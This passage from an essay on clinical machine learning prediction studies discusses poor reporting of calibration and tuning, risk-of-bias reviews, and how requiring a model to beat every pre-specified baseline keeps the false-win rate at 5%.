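The checklists don't contain a requirement for baselines, and no study has measured how often papers would meet one, but compliance with related advice is poor. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 review of 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression. Of these, 56 (79%) didn't report calibration, only one reported clinical usefulness, and more than half didn't clearly describe their tuning.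 Without that description, readers can't tell whether the researchers tuned the baseline as carefully as the model.

Arina, Kaczorek and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of Complications and Prognostication in Perioperative Medicine*, applied the older version of PROBAST to 103 machine learning studies of surgical patients and rated 90% as having a high or unclear risk of bias. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 meta-analysis, kept the older version because many studies don't report tuning, calibration and thresholds, so the newer version would mostly have measured poor reporting.

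Zeng and colleagues examined 1,875 studies in high-impact journals that compared models by cross-validation and found that 54% didn't clearly report a statistical test or a confidence interval. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) introduces a scoring system that will make it easier to track whether reporting improves.

### The cost of adding baselines

Constant answers and existing scores add little work as baselines because they need no training. A well-tuned regression takes longer, but much less time than most of the models compared with it, and the automated baselines of Ellington and colleagues suggest that software can do part of the work. Researchers may still object that every extra baseline is another chance to pick a weak one.

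If a model is no better than any of four baselines, and each comparison is independent with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one significant win is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. Researchers who run all four comparisons and publish only the most favorable one will therefore often report a false success.

Researchers can avoid this problem by claiming a win only when the model beats every baseline in the protocol. Extra baselines then can't raise the risk of a false claim above 5%. A claim is false only if the model is no better than at least one baseline, and the test against that baseline has at most a 5% chance of a false win. Adding a weak baseline doesn't make a win easier to claim, because the model still has to beat the strong ones.

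Under this rule, a model that really is better than all four baselines may miss significance against one of them by chance, so the study needs more patients. Researchers can reduce the number of extra patients needed by using the training data to choose the strongest baseline and naming it as the main comparator before they open the test set. Choosing it by its test score would be unfair to the model, since the highest score is probably partly due to luck.

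Researchers can still write a protocol that names only weak baselines. Reviewers can catch this if the protocol explains why each baseline was chosen and what doctors currently use. They can also ask for a missing comparison before publication, when the researchers still have the data and can run it on the same patients.
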